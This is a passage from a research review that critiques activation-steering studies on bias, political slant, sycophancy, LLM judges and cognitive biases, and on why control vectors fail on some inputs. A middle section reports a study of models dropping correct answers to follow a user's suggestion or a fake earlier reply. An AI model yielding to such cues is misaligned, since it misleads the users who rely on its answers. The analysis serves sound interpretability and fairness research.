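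The ablation doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the gradient-based direction changes the activations less. The strength multiplies an activation's component along the direction, so if that component is small, the same strength has less effect on everything, including the answer rate and perplexity. The results are consistent with this explanation, since on those 500 age questions the original vector changed preference by 13.2 points and the gradient-based one by 3.1. A fairer comparison would adjust the strengths until both edits changed either the activations or preference by the same amount, then compare the side effects.

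The new direction did not help in Llama-3.2-3B. The original vector had little effect on that model's answer rate and reduced stereotyped preference by 5 points. The new direction left the answer rate unchanged but increased stereotyped preference by 1.2 points.

### Do bias directions represent confidence?

Buttigieg, Madigan and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in their title, *Latent space bias directions in LLMs capture confidence, not fairness*. According to Li and colleagues, the paper showed that directions from contrast pairs can encode confidence and make a model decline to answer.

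FairSteer's vectors contrast answers that name a person with the answer "unknown", and they are nearly identical for different social groups. Steering with one could therefore make a model look fairer on ambiguous questions about any group without changing what it associates with old people or Muslims.

Li and colleagues' vector differs in that both answers in its pairs name a person, so a general willingness to commit should mostly cancel out. They nevertheless describe it as largely a confidence direction, and say it is almost the same as a separately estimated "non-committal" direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But in their appendix, that figure is the similarity between the vector before and after they removed the non-committal direction from it, and the vector's similarity to the non-committal direction is about zero. If the two had been the same, the removal would have left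 almost nothing.

The paper's other evidence is that the vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient-based direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.016. Two random directions would probably also be nearly perpendicular, so this is little evidence of what the vector represents. The experiments show that a bias vector can make a model stop answering, but damage from a very strong edit explains the result here at least as well as confidence does.

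Ordinary training can also make a model look fairer by making it decline to answer. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models in *Bias Similarity Measurement* and concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly makes the model abstain. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) estimates each model's underlying preference for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers. This separates directional bias from overconfidence, which a single BBQ score cannot do, and the paper found that models differ in both.

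### Which earlier gains are in doubt

FairSteer's low bias scores are the most likely to reflect unanswered questions rather than less bias, because its vectors are built to point towards "unknown". The evidence is stronger for the version with a probe than for the one that always steers. The probe version reached 90% accuracy on BBQ in Llama-3-8B, which a model cannot do by declining every question. The gains on UnQover are weaker evidence of reduced bias than they seemed, since its questions are unanswerable and a model that always declined them would score 100%.

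The BBQ gains that Siddique and colleagues report probably reflect better accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the model became more even-handed between groups. Separate accuracies for ambiguous and disambiguated questions would largely settle whether it did. Their CLEAR-Bias results could have a similar problem if a refusal counts as a non-stereotyped answer. StereoSet, where the gain was 1 point, avoids this problem because its third option is an unrelated sentence, not a cautious answer. Li and colleagues likewise found no consistent change in StereoSet's stereotype score across four models, and almost no change in how often the models chose a sensible sentence over an unrelated one.

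Tests without an "unknown" option can have a related weakness. Cyberey and colleagues' gender score, for example, is a difference between two probabilities. If an edit lowered "female" from 0.6 to 0.06 and "male" from 0.2 to 0.02, the score would shrink from 0.4 to 0.04, although "female" would still be three times as likely as "male". Reporting the ratio, or the total probability of the two answers, would reveal the problem.

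The hiring results are in much less doubt. Karvonen and Marks' models had to accept or reject each applicant, so they could not close the race gap by leaving difficult cases undecided. A model could still have closed it by rejecting everyone, as Gemma did after Nguyen and Tan deleted its race subspace, but the interview rates Karvonen and Marks reported stayed between 33% and 87%. The dialect study also avoids the problem of undecided answers, because it compared two continuations and had no neutral option.

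## Political slant, sycophancy and other similar behaviours

Unlike the questions in BBQ, most political questions have no answer key, so anyone who wants to reduce a model's slant first has to decide what counts as neutral and how to measure the distance from it. Errors caused by misleading hints are easier to score, because the model's answer without the hint shows whether it would otherwise have been correct.

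### Vectors from opposed political statements

The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, turned its statements into politically opposed pairs in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They trained a probe at each of five layers in two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeek, and used the probes' weights as control vectors. "Individual" steering adds one layer's vector at that layer, while "ensemble" steering averages the five vectors and adds the average at all five layers.

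They measured slant by counting words from two lists:

slant = (words from list A − words from list B) / (words from either list)

On the social axis, for example, "equality" and "rights" count as progressive, while "traditional" and "heritage" count as conservative.

In English, the ensemble reduced social slant by about 50% but economic slant by less than 5%. Individual vectors reduced economic slant by up to 30% but social slant by less than 5%. The comparison is uneven because the ensemble edits five layers and an individual vector edits one. The ensemble also lowered the quality of Mistral's answers and of answers to economic prompts in Punjabi. The quality score only penalises unsuitable length, repeated words and a lack of grammatical sentences, so it would not penalise a fluent but wrong answer.

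A vector from one language may not suit another. In a follow-up, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, rotated each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible, then computed one shared vector from biased to neutral activations. They also varied the strength with the model's confidence:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one next token and 1 when it assigns every token the same probability. The paper's formula subtracts the vector, which would push activations away from neutral, so one of the signs is presumably a misprint.

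This time, a classifier labelled each answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Strong answers scored plus or minus 10 points and moderate ones plus or minus 5, multiplied by the classifier's confidence. The table shows averages over the 62 statements for some of the languages. According to the paper, negative scores are left-wing or libertarian, and positive scores are right-wing or authoritarian.

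| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| Urdu | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

The average moved towards zero in all 32 languages, by 56% to 69%. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 14 languages before steering and in 7 afterwards.

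These large, consistent reductions don't necessarily mean the model became more balanced. The confidence intervals also narrowed, typically by a third to a half, so scores on individual statements became less extreme, as they would if the answers were vaguer. The score may also partly measure the model's tendency to agree rather than its political views, unless the researchers reversed the sign for left-wing statements. Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga have the highest scores, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads in a language it knows poorly would produce the same pattern.

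### Where partisan signals appear

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find where the model represents party politics. It measured the probes' accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, which is 0.5 by chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then rose slightly to 0.945.

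Difference in means reached 0.715 at layer 18, compared with 0.945 for the probe. Tam takes this gap as evidence that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be true, but a probe can separate groups better than difference in means even when the concept has only one dimension.

She then used the probe's direction to steer the model on 150 political prompts, changing the activation at layer 18 by 15% to 30% of its length. When steered left, the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with a study from the Economic Policy Institute that found benefits for low-paid workers. When steered right, it cited a Cato Institute study on the cost to families. Steering also affected some prompts without explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right.

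Projection removal was less predictable. With it, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care" and still gave a left-leaning answer to a prompt about repealing Obamacare. Other directions may carry part of the slant, or later layers may restore it.

The steered model also invented quotations from real people. Even at the lowest strength, steering to the right produced a statement about a "massive tax increase", attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, that Tam could not trace. This side effect is serious because a false quotation can do more harm than a slanted adjective. However, projection removal also produced an invented byline, and Tam's examples include no completions from the unsteered model or from random vectors. Llama 3.1 8B may invent sources fairly often without steering, in which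 case steering mainly changes which people the false quotations are attributed to.

A single left–right vector can also mix different political ideas. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the one for state authority, which they class as right-wing. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Adding the equality vector at layer 8 could therefore also make the model more authoritarian.

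Steering worked best in the middle layers, as in many of the earlier experiments. At a strength of 2, a right-leaning vector made Mistral-7B give an enthusiastic answer about inherited wealth, and at 2.5 the answer broke down into repeated phrases such as "fully support agree agree". Hu and colleagues show these changes mostly through examples, so it is unclear how reliably the vectors work across questions.

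### What questionnaires and word counts miss

Word counts are a poor measure of slant. The sentence "The free market has done nothing about inequality" contains one right-wing term and one left-wing term from Nadeem and colleagues' lists, so it scores zero despite its obvious slant. An answer that avoids every listed word also scores zero. Steering could therefore improve the score by changing the model's vocabulary without changing its argument.

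A questionnaire avoids this problem but only tests the model's answers when asked for an opinion. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about the social impact of taxing the rich to help the poor, while steering it politically to the right. They converted the activations at each layer into word predictions, which approximate the model's output if it stopped at that layer. "Negative" was the top prediction until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, as in "This is a subjective question". A questionnaire would record no opinion, but the same steering could still affect an essay or a summary, where nothing prompts the model to decline.

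Models can also use information that they don't report accurately. When Tam asked Llama directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time, although a probe could separate the parties well. Some of this gap comes from comparing accuracy with AUC, and from tweets with no political content. But in the hiring experiments, models also treated applicants differently by race without mentioning race in their explanations.

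A neutral score on the Political Compass Test is therefore weak evidence that a model will summarise the news or advise a voter neutrally. In a better test, the steered and unsteered models would do ordinary writing tasks, and readers with different political views would compare the results without knowing which model wrote them. The test would also cover the sources each model cites, because the slant in Tam's model often appeared in its choice of people and organisations to cite.

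### Sycophancy and other errors caused by cues

A user who writes "I think the answer is C" can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this and six other cues in multiple-choice questions. The others include an irrelevant fact, a bad argument, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen the wrong option. The study compares base models, which had learned only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions across five model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

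They counted an answer as "flipped" if the model was right without the cue but chose the wrong option suggested by the cue when it was present, and as "resisted" if the model was right both times. The table shows the percentage of these answers that flipped, calculated from the counts they reported.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6 | 31.7 |
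| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4 | 23.6 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training largely creates this weakness. Their main comparison uses raw numbers of flips, which exaggerates the difference because the base models gave far fewer correct answers initially. The percentages still show a large gap in four of the five families. Some of this gap may come from the prompts, which suit chat models better. Most base models rarely gave a usable answer when the prompt contained a misleading argument. The questions that base models get right may also be the easy ones.

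OLMo provides better evidence because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage, in which the model learns from example responses. Qwen is a clear exception, possibly because its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of the base model's training data, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

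### Does each cue have its own direction?

For each cue, Gupta and colleagues computed a vector as the difference in mean activations between cases where the model flipped its answer and cases where it resisted. The cue is present in both groups, so the vector should represent giving in to the cue rather than just its presence. They built each vector from three sets of questions and tested it on a fourth. The average AUC for telling flipped from resisted answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and balancing the answer letters made little difference. The vectors could still partly represent uncertainty, since a model is probably easier to sway on questions it finds hard.

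The vectors for different cues often pointed in quite different directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply both point the model to a particular answer, but their vectors had cosine similarities of only −0.25 to 0.40. Qwen's vectors were more alike, with similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 among four of its cues.

However, a vector for one cue often corrected errors caused by another. In Llama, a cue's own vector recovered 29.2% of flipped answers, other cues' vectors recovered 21.9%, and a random vector recovered 0.8%. The figures for Qwen were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. About three-quarters of the benefit transferred, even in Llama, where directions for different cues had an average similarity of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues emphasise that the biases are distinct, but the overlap in effect seems at least as important for someone trying to correct them.

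That test used the strengths that recovered the most errors. To limit the damage, Gupta and colleagues then chose one strength for each model that kept at least 90% of resisted answers correct. The last two columns below are estimates based on their percentages and the number of answers of each type.

| Model | Flipped answers recovered | Resisted answers kept | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
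|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% | 740 | 620 |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% | 790 | 270 |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% | 760 | 260 |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% | 730 | 540 |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% | 440 | 240 |

Each model gained more correct answers than it lost, though Qwen did so only by a small margin. Every prompt in this comparison contained a misleading cue. On the same questions without cues, the vectors turned 2% to 6% of correct answers into wrong ones.

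This makes constant steering a bad idea in ordinary use. If Llama received 1,000 questions that it can answer, and 100 of them contained a misleading cue, it would follow the cue on about 47. Steering would correct three or four of those answers but spoil between 18 and 54 of the answers to the other 900 questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when a detector finds a cue, as FairSteer does for social bias.

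The experiments also required the model to answer immediately with a single letter. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the original one, so these vectors may be of little use for models that reason before answering.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and irrelevant details can affect the grades. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10. They then changed each answer's presentation while trying to keep its content the same. For example, they added a note that only 19% of reviewers had rated the answer highly, or that its author was "a known extremist".

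Unfavourable changes lowered every judge's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, poor reviews lowered scores the most, by 1.56 points, while an emotional tone lowered them by only 0.07. Favourable changes had much smaller effects. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised Llama's scores by about 0.8 points, but good reviews lowered them by 0.46.

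Some of this may not be bias. A bad review can be evidence of a bad answer, particularly for a judge that can't check the answer. The published prompts have a place for the answer but not the question, which would make checking even harder. Human raters considered the altered answers equally good, but they compared both versions side by side and could see that the content was the same.

Xu and colleagues built their vectors from cases in which an unfavourable change lowered the score by at least two points. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added a vector to unaltered answers to reproduce the bias and subtracted it from altered ones to undo it. They measured the results by Wasserstein distance, here the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into another.

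| Unfavourable change | Shift from adding vector | Shift from random vector | Distance removed by subtracting vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Bad reviews | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Unreviewed AI text | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

The vectors were 6 to 11 times as effective as random ones, so the effect isn't just damage to the model. Subtracting them restored more of the original distribution than rewriting the text did, and rewriting removed 9% to 15% of the distance. But rewriting is a strange baseline, because the reviews appear in a note after an unchanged answer, and deleting the note would restore the original score exactly.

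Part of each vector may simply lower scores in general, because Xu and colleagues selected cases in which the score fell. A vector for the wrong type of bias still had 40% to 50% of the effect. The vector for bad reviews also worked best at layer 31 of 32, where an edit is close to changing the score directly. Subtracting such a vector could raise the scores of answers that deserve low ones. A matching distribution of scores doesn't rule this out, because individual scores can still be wrong. After the correction for bad reviews, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.67.

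Xu and colleagues present steering as a causal test, not a way to correct judges. Detection may be more useful in practice. A simple classifier based on the bias directions predicted which scores would fall, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that they had not used to build the vectors, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

### Cognitive biases

Psychologists use "cognitive bias" for systematic errors in human judgment. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for four families of such errors. Judgment biases include letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and information-processing biases include preferring whichever product comes first in a comparison. The paper uses the BBQ benchmark to measure social biases. Response biases include choosing the first option in a survey.

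Huang and colleagues derived their vectors from pairs of prompts that gave opposite advice. One prompt might suggest that items listed first deserve closer attention, while the other warned that order does not indicate quality. Probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Huang's team interprets this as evidence that models represent the biases as directions, but the probes may only have recognised the advice. The team had already found this problem in an earlier version, in which only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction.

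One study steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with 31 strengths at each of three layers, using 100 samples for each family. The best settings reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. The score is 0.5 without steering, so a 28% reduction means about 14 fewer biased answers in 100.

Much of this improvement could be luck from choosing the best of 93 settings. If steering only reshuffled the answers at random, the number of biased answers in 100 would have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 93 independent attempts would have about 12 fewer biased answers than average. Neighbouring strengths give similar results, so there were fewer independent attempts, but even the best of ten would have about 8 fewer. Testing the chosen settings on new questions would show how much of the reduction is real.

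The controls are also discouraging, because random directions reduced bias too, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Vectors for one family of biases worked about as well on the others, with average reductions of 0.13 and 0.14 in the score. Huang and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture something broad about bias, but a simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance makes these errors less frequent.

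The effect on other abilities differed sharply between the models. Llama lost less than 1 percentage point on average across 25 other tests. Qwen lost 0.3 points with the settings for social bias, 1.1 for response bias, 10.8 for information processing and 19.0 for judgment. For the last two families, the sweep had selected the highest available strength at the first layer.

Huang and colleagues recommend prompts for social and response biases, where instructions helped, and steering for the other two families, with careful monitoring of the model's abilities. Prompting made judgment biases slightly worse, which is a reason to look for an alternative, but a 19-point loss is far too much to accept for a reduction that a random vector nearly matches.

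## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Most of the results so far are averages, which can hide many failures. In the experiments on misleading cues, for example, steering corrected some of Qwen's wrong answers but spoiled almost as many right ones. The same can happen with a social bias. Suppose a control vector meant to remove a penalty against women raises the logit for approval by 3 for two female loan applicants and lowers it by 1.5 for a third. The average effect is +1.5, but the third woman is worse off than without steering. Her application is an anti-steerable input, which means the vector moves the output in the opposite direction from the one intended.

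### How often steering backfires

Early work mostly showed that steering could succeed on selected behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested individual inputs and found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of them. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all, and vectors could fail when the prompt changed. They also warned that people will want to use steering vectors for behaviours a model does not normally produce, which is harder.

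Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these failures in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They applied contrastive activation addition at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. For each test question, they measured how much the vector changed the difference between the logit for the answer that shows the behaviour and the logit for the answer that doesn't.

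They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions for or against the behaviour and some with five worked examples. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type of prompt. In individual question sets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. Even in the six sets where steering worked best, it was 9.5% to 22.5%.

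A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move about half of the inputs in each direction by chance. If the effects follow a bell curve and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their average. With an average effect of +1, individual effects of −1.3 and +3.3 would both be common.

However, this measure counts a shift of 0.01 the same as a shift of 3, and many of the wrong-way shifts may be too small to change an answer. The experiments also cover only multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found vectors effective for steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of written summaries, so these percentages may not describe longer text.

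Better prompts do not seem to solve the problem. Vectors built from different types of prompt sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. This suggests that the cause is how the model represents each behaviour, although all seven prompt types used the same underlying questions, so any faults in those questions could affect every vector.

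### Warning signs in the contrast pairs

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the contrast pairs that predict how well a control vector will work. The vector is the average of the differences between the activations in each pair, and one property is whether those differences point in a similar direction. If activations had only two numbers, you could draw each difference as an arrow on paper.

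Suppose three pairs give the arrows (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). All three point roughly to the right, as does their average, (3, 0). Now suppose the arrows are (3, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). One points right, one mostly up and one mostly down, and their average is (0.33, 0). This average is a ninth as long as the first average, and it points slightly away from two of the three arrows. If each input responds to movement along its own arrow, adding this vector would help one input and slightly hurt the other two.

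The average cosine similarity between the arrows and their vector measures this agreement, and is 0.97 for the first set and 0.12 for the second. Among the 36 sets of questions, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

The link with effect size may be partly arithmetic. If all the differences have the same length, the vector's length is that length multiplied by the average cosine similarity, so scattered pairs produce a short vector. Braun and colleagues mostly added their vectors at a strength of 1, so they steered more weakly with the vectors from scattered sets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's later thesis, also found that the individual differences were shorter in the less steerable sets. Weaker steering explains a smaller effect, but it doesn't readily explain why more inputs moved the wrong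 way.

A more sophisticated average would not help either. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. But the best single vector can still work poorly, as with the second set of arrows.

The other predictor is how cleanly the two groups separate along the vector. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the vector and calculate

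d′ = distance between the group averages / √(average of the two groups' variances)

In the earlier gender example, the average projections were 4.8 for women and −0.2 for men, a distance of 5. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 5 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 5, d′ is 1, and a cutoff halfway between the averages would put about 31% of each group on the wrong side, assuming both groups follow bell curves. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

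The thesis repeated this test with directions from two linear classifiers. These directions separated the groups with little overlap, even in sets that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and difference in means misses it, because the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random. The thesis measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers, so a fair test would need new ones.

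Collecting more pairs has limited value, because in most sets a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The more steerable sets reached a stable vector sooner, so comparing vectors built from each half of the data is a quick check of steerability. But a stable vector may still steer poorly, since the average of scattered pairs also stabilizes with enough data.

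Geometry may also help predict which sparse autoencoder features can be steered. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.49 in magnitude between how steerable a feature was and how close its direction was to that of its most similar neighbour, in a 9-billion-parameter model.

Braun and colleagues' evidence comes from one layer of one model, and they are unsure whether their findings apply to methods that do more than add a fixed vector. One such method is affine editing, which moves activations on opposite sides of the midpoint in opposite directions, so it is meant to affect different inputs differently.

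### Differences between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of vector derived from activation patching. The models came from many families and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both kinds of vector are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For example, a prompt might list five countries with their capitals, followed by a sixth country whose capital the model has to name. The researcher saves what the model computed from the examples and inserts it into a prompt that contains only the sixth country.

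A task vector is the whole residual stream activation at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which the researcher adds to the residual stream. To select the heads, the researcher patches each head's average activation into a prompt with mismatched examples, measures how far this restores the correct answer, and keeps the heads that restore it most.

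The table shows the percentage of all combinations of model and task in which each method reached a given share of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation.

| Method | At least 50% of that accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
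| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The "best settings" row is generous because it reports the highest score from many attempts. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which is about 2,000 combinations in a model with 32 layers. Even with the best combination, function vectors failed to reach half of the target accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

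Results also varied between models. Instruction-tuned models generally did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. All seven models with 13 billion or more parameters that were tested with task vectors responded reasonably well. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of all the heads in the model. This is evidence against the idea that a few heads carry the task. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained the failures.

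Replacing five examples is a stricter requirement than shifting a preference, and none of these tasks involves social bias. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a method for making vectors will work in a new model, even a closely related one.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with its main alternatives on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two Gemma 2 models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

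score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any zero rating makes the score zero. The table shows averages over both models and two layers in each. "Detection" is the AUC for recognising text that contains the concept.

| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
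| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means and probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the weaker ones for producing it. This is strong evidence that a direction can detect a concept well without being good for changing it.

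AxBench probably understates how well difference in means works, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote the texts that did not, in response to different instructions. The vector therefore also includes differences in the two models' writing styles and in the subjects of the instructions. Matched pairs, such as identical résumés with different names, avoid this problem. AxBench also tests whether a vector makes the model mention a concept, such as a bridge, which is a different task from making it treat two applicants equally.

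Later results have changed the ranking. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an activation edit to imitate the changes that a prompt produces inside the model. At layer 20 of both models, the edit scored higher than prompting and LoRA, although it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 on the smaller model, close to LoRA's 0.914. LoRA had scored about 0.64 on that model in the original benchmark. The results therefore depend heavily on how carefully researchers tune each method, and scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

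*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can also beat simple baselines. It tested 20 strengths for each feature and kept the best, but the prompts had no comparable setting. Choosing the best strength can favour steering unless the final scores come from new instructions.

Results also depend on the choice of score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only answers that met a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. As the minimum rose from 1.0 to 1.5 out of 2, the gap between methods shrank from 186 percentage points to 46, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

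Prompting therefore no longer clearly beats editing on AxBench, but the edits that rival it require training. Most of the bias experiments used simpler vectors, so each one needs to be compared with a good prompt. In the realistic hiring tests, instructions against discrimination left large race gaps that affine editing removed, so how the methods rank on AxBench concepts such as bridges does not establish which works better for bias.

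### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples in ordinary language models to two common assumptions about control vectors. The first is that a vector's direction determines the concept and its strength determines how much of that concept appears. The second is that adding two vectors produces both concepts.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector to steer for four tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector steered for only one of the tasks, and the task was different each time. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each worked for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but concludes that researchers should not count on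 it and should rely on thorough tests of what an edit does.

One objection to trained vectors is that they are unnatural, because gradient descent can find directions that the model never uses. A gender vector computed from average activations at least reflects a difference between real texts. Hewitt sees no reason to consider averages more natural, since an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object. He adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, which he says may be possible.

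Some evidence supports his doubts about ordinary vectors. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. But this could also mean that the autoencoder represents these concepts badly. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that adding a perpendicular component to a vector barely changed its effect, so a vector's success does not show that it is the model's own direction for the concept.

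Hewitt is right that "natural" needs a definition, but he trained his vectors to behave strangely, and a typical gender vector isn't trained to do that. His vectors prove that such directions exist, but not that researchers often find them by accident.

His results also don't necessarily require complicated processing inside the model. In the earlier example with "he", "she" and "lady", each logit changed at a constant rate, yet the most likely word changed as the strength increased. Something similar can happen with sums. Suppose a model can give a gender-neutral reply, a race-neutral reply or a refusal, and all three start with a logit of 0:

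| Edit | Gender-neutral reply | Race-neutral reply | Refusal | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender vector | 6 | 0 | 4 | Gender-neutral reply (88%) |
| Race vector | 0 | 6 | 4 | Race-neutral reply (88%) |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 8 | Refusal (79%) |

Each vector seems to work when tested alone, but together they make the model refuse, because each has a refusal component too small to notice until the two are combined. Every logit in this example is a simple sum, so the problem would exist even if the vectors' effects added linearly.

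### Turning up a vector or adding several

Increasing the strength of a bias vector can therefore produce a different behaviour instead of a larger reduction in bias. The very strong edit that made Qwen answer "unknown" to questions about religion may be an example. A test at strength 2 is weak evidence about strength 4, and good results at both don't guarantee a good result at strength 3.

Adding a vector also changes the activation's length. A perpendicular vector a fifth as long as the activation makes it only 2% longer, but one of equal length makes it 41% longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* describes rotating the activation towards the vector instead, which keeps its length the same. This improves steering on several benchmarks, although it is unclear whether keeping the length exactly constant is the reason.

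Overlapping vectors cause another problem. Suppose the gender and race vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding both at a strength of 3 moves the activation by 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 along each direction, 50% more than intended. Making the vectors perpendicular prevents this excess, but it doesn't fix the hidden refusal in the previous example.

Researchers should test the exact combination of vectors and strengths they plan to use. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, which they edited together. Adding a third direction for age would require a new test of all three, because directions that work separately may fail when combined.

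### Checks that would reveal a failure

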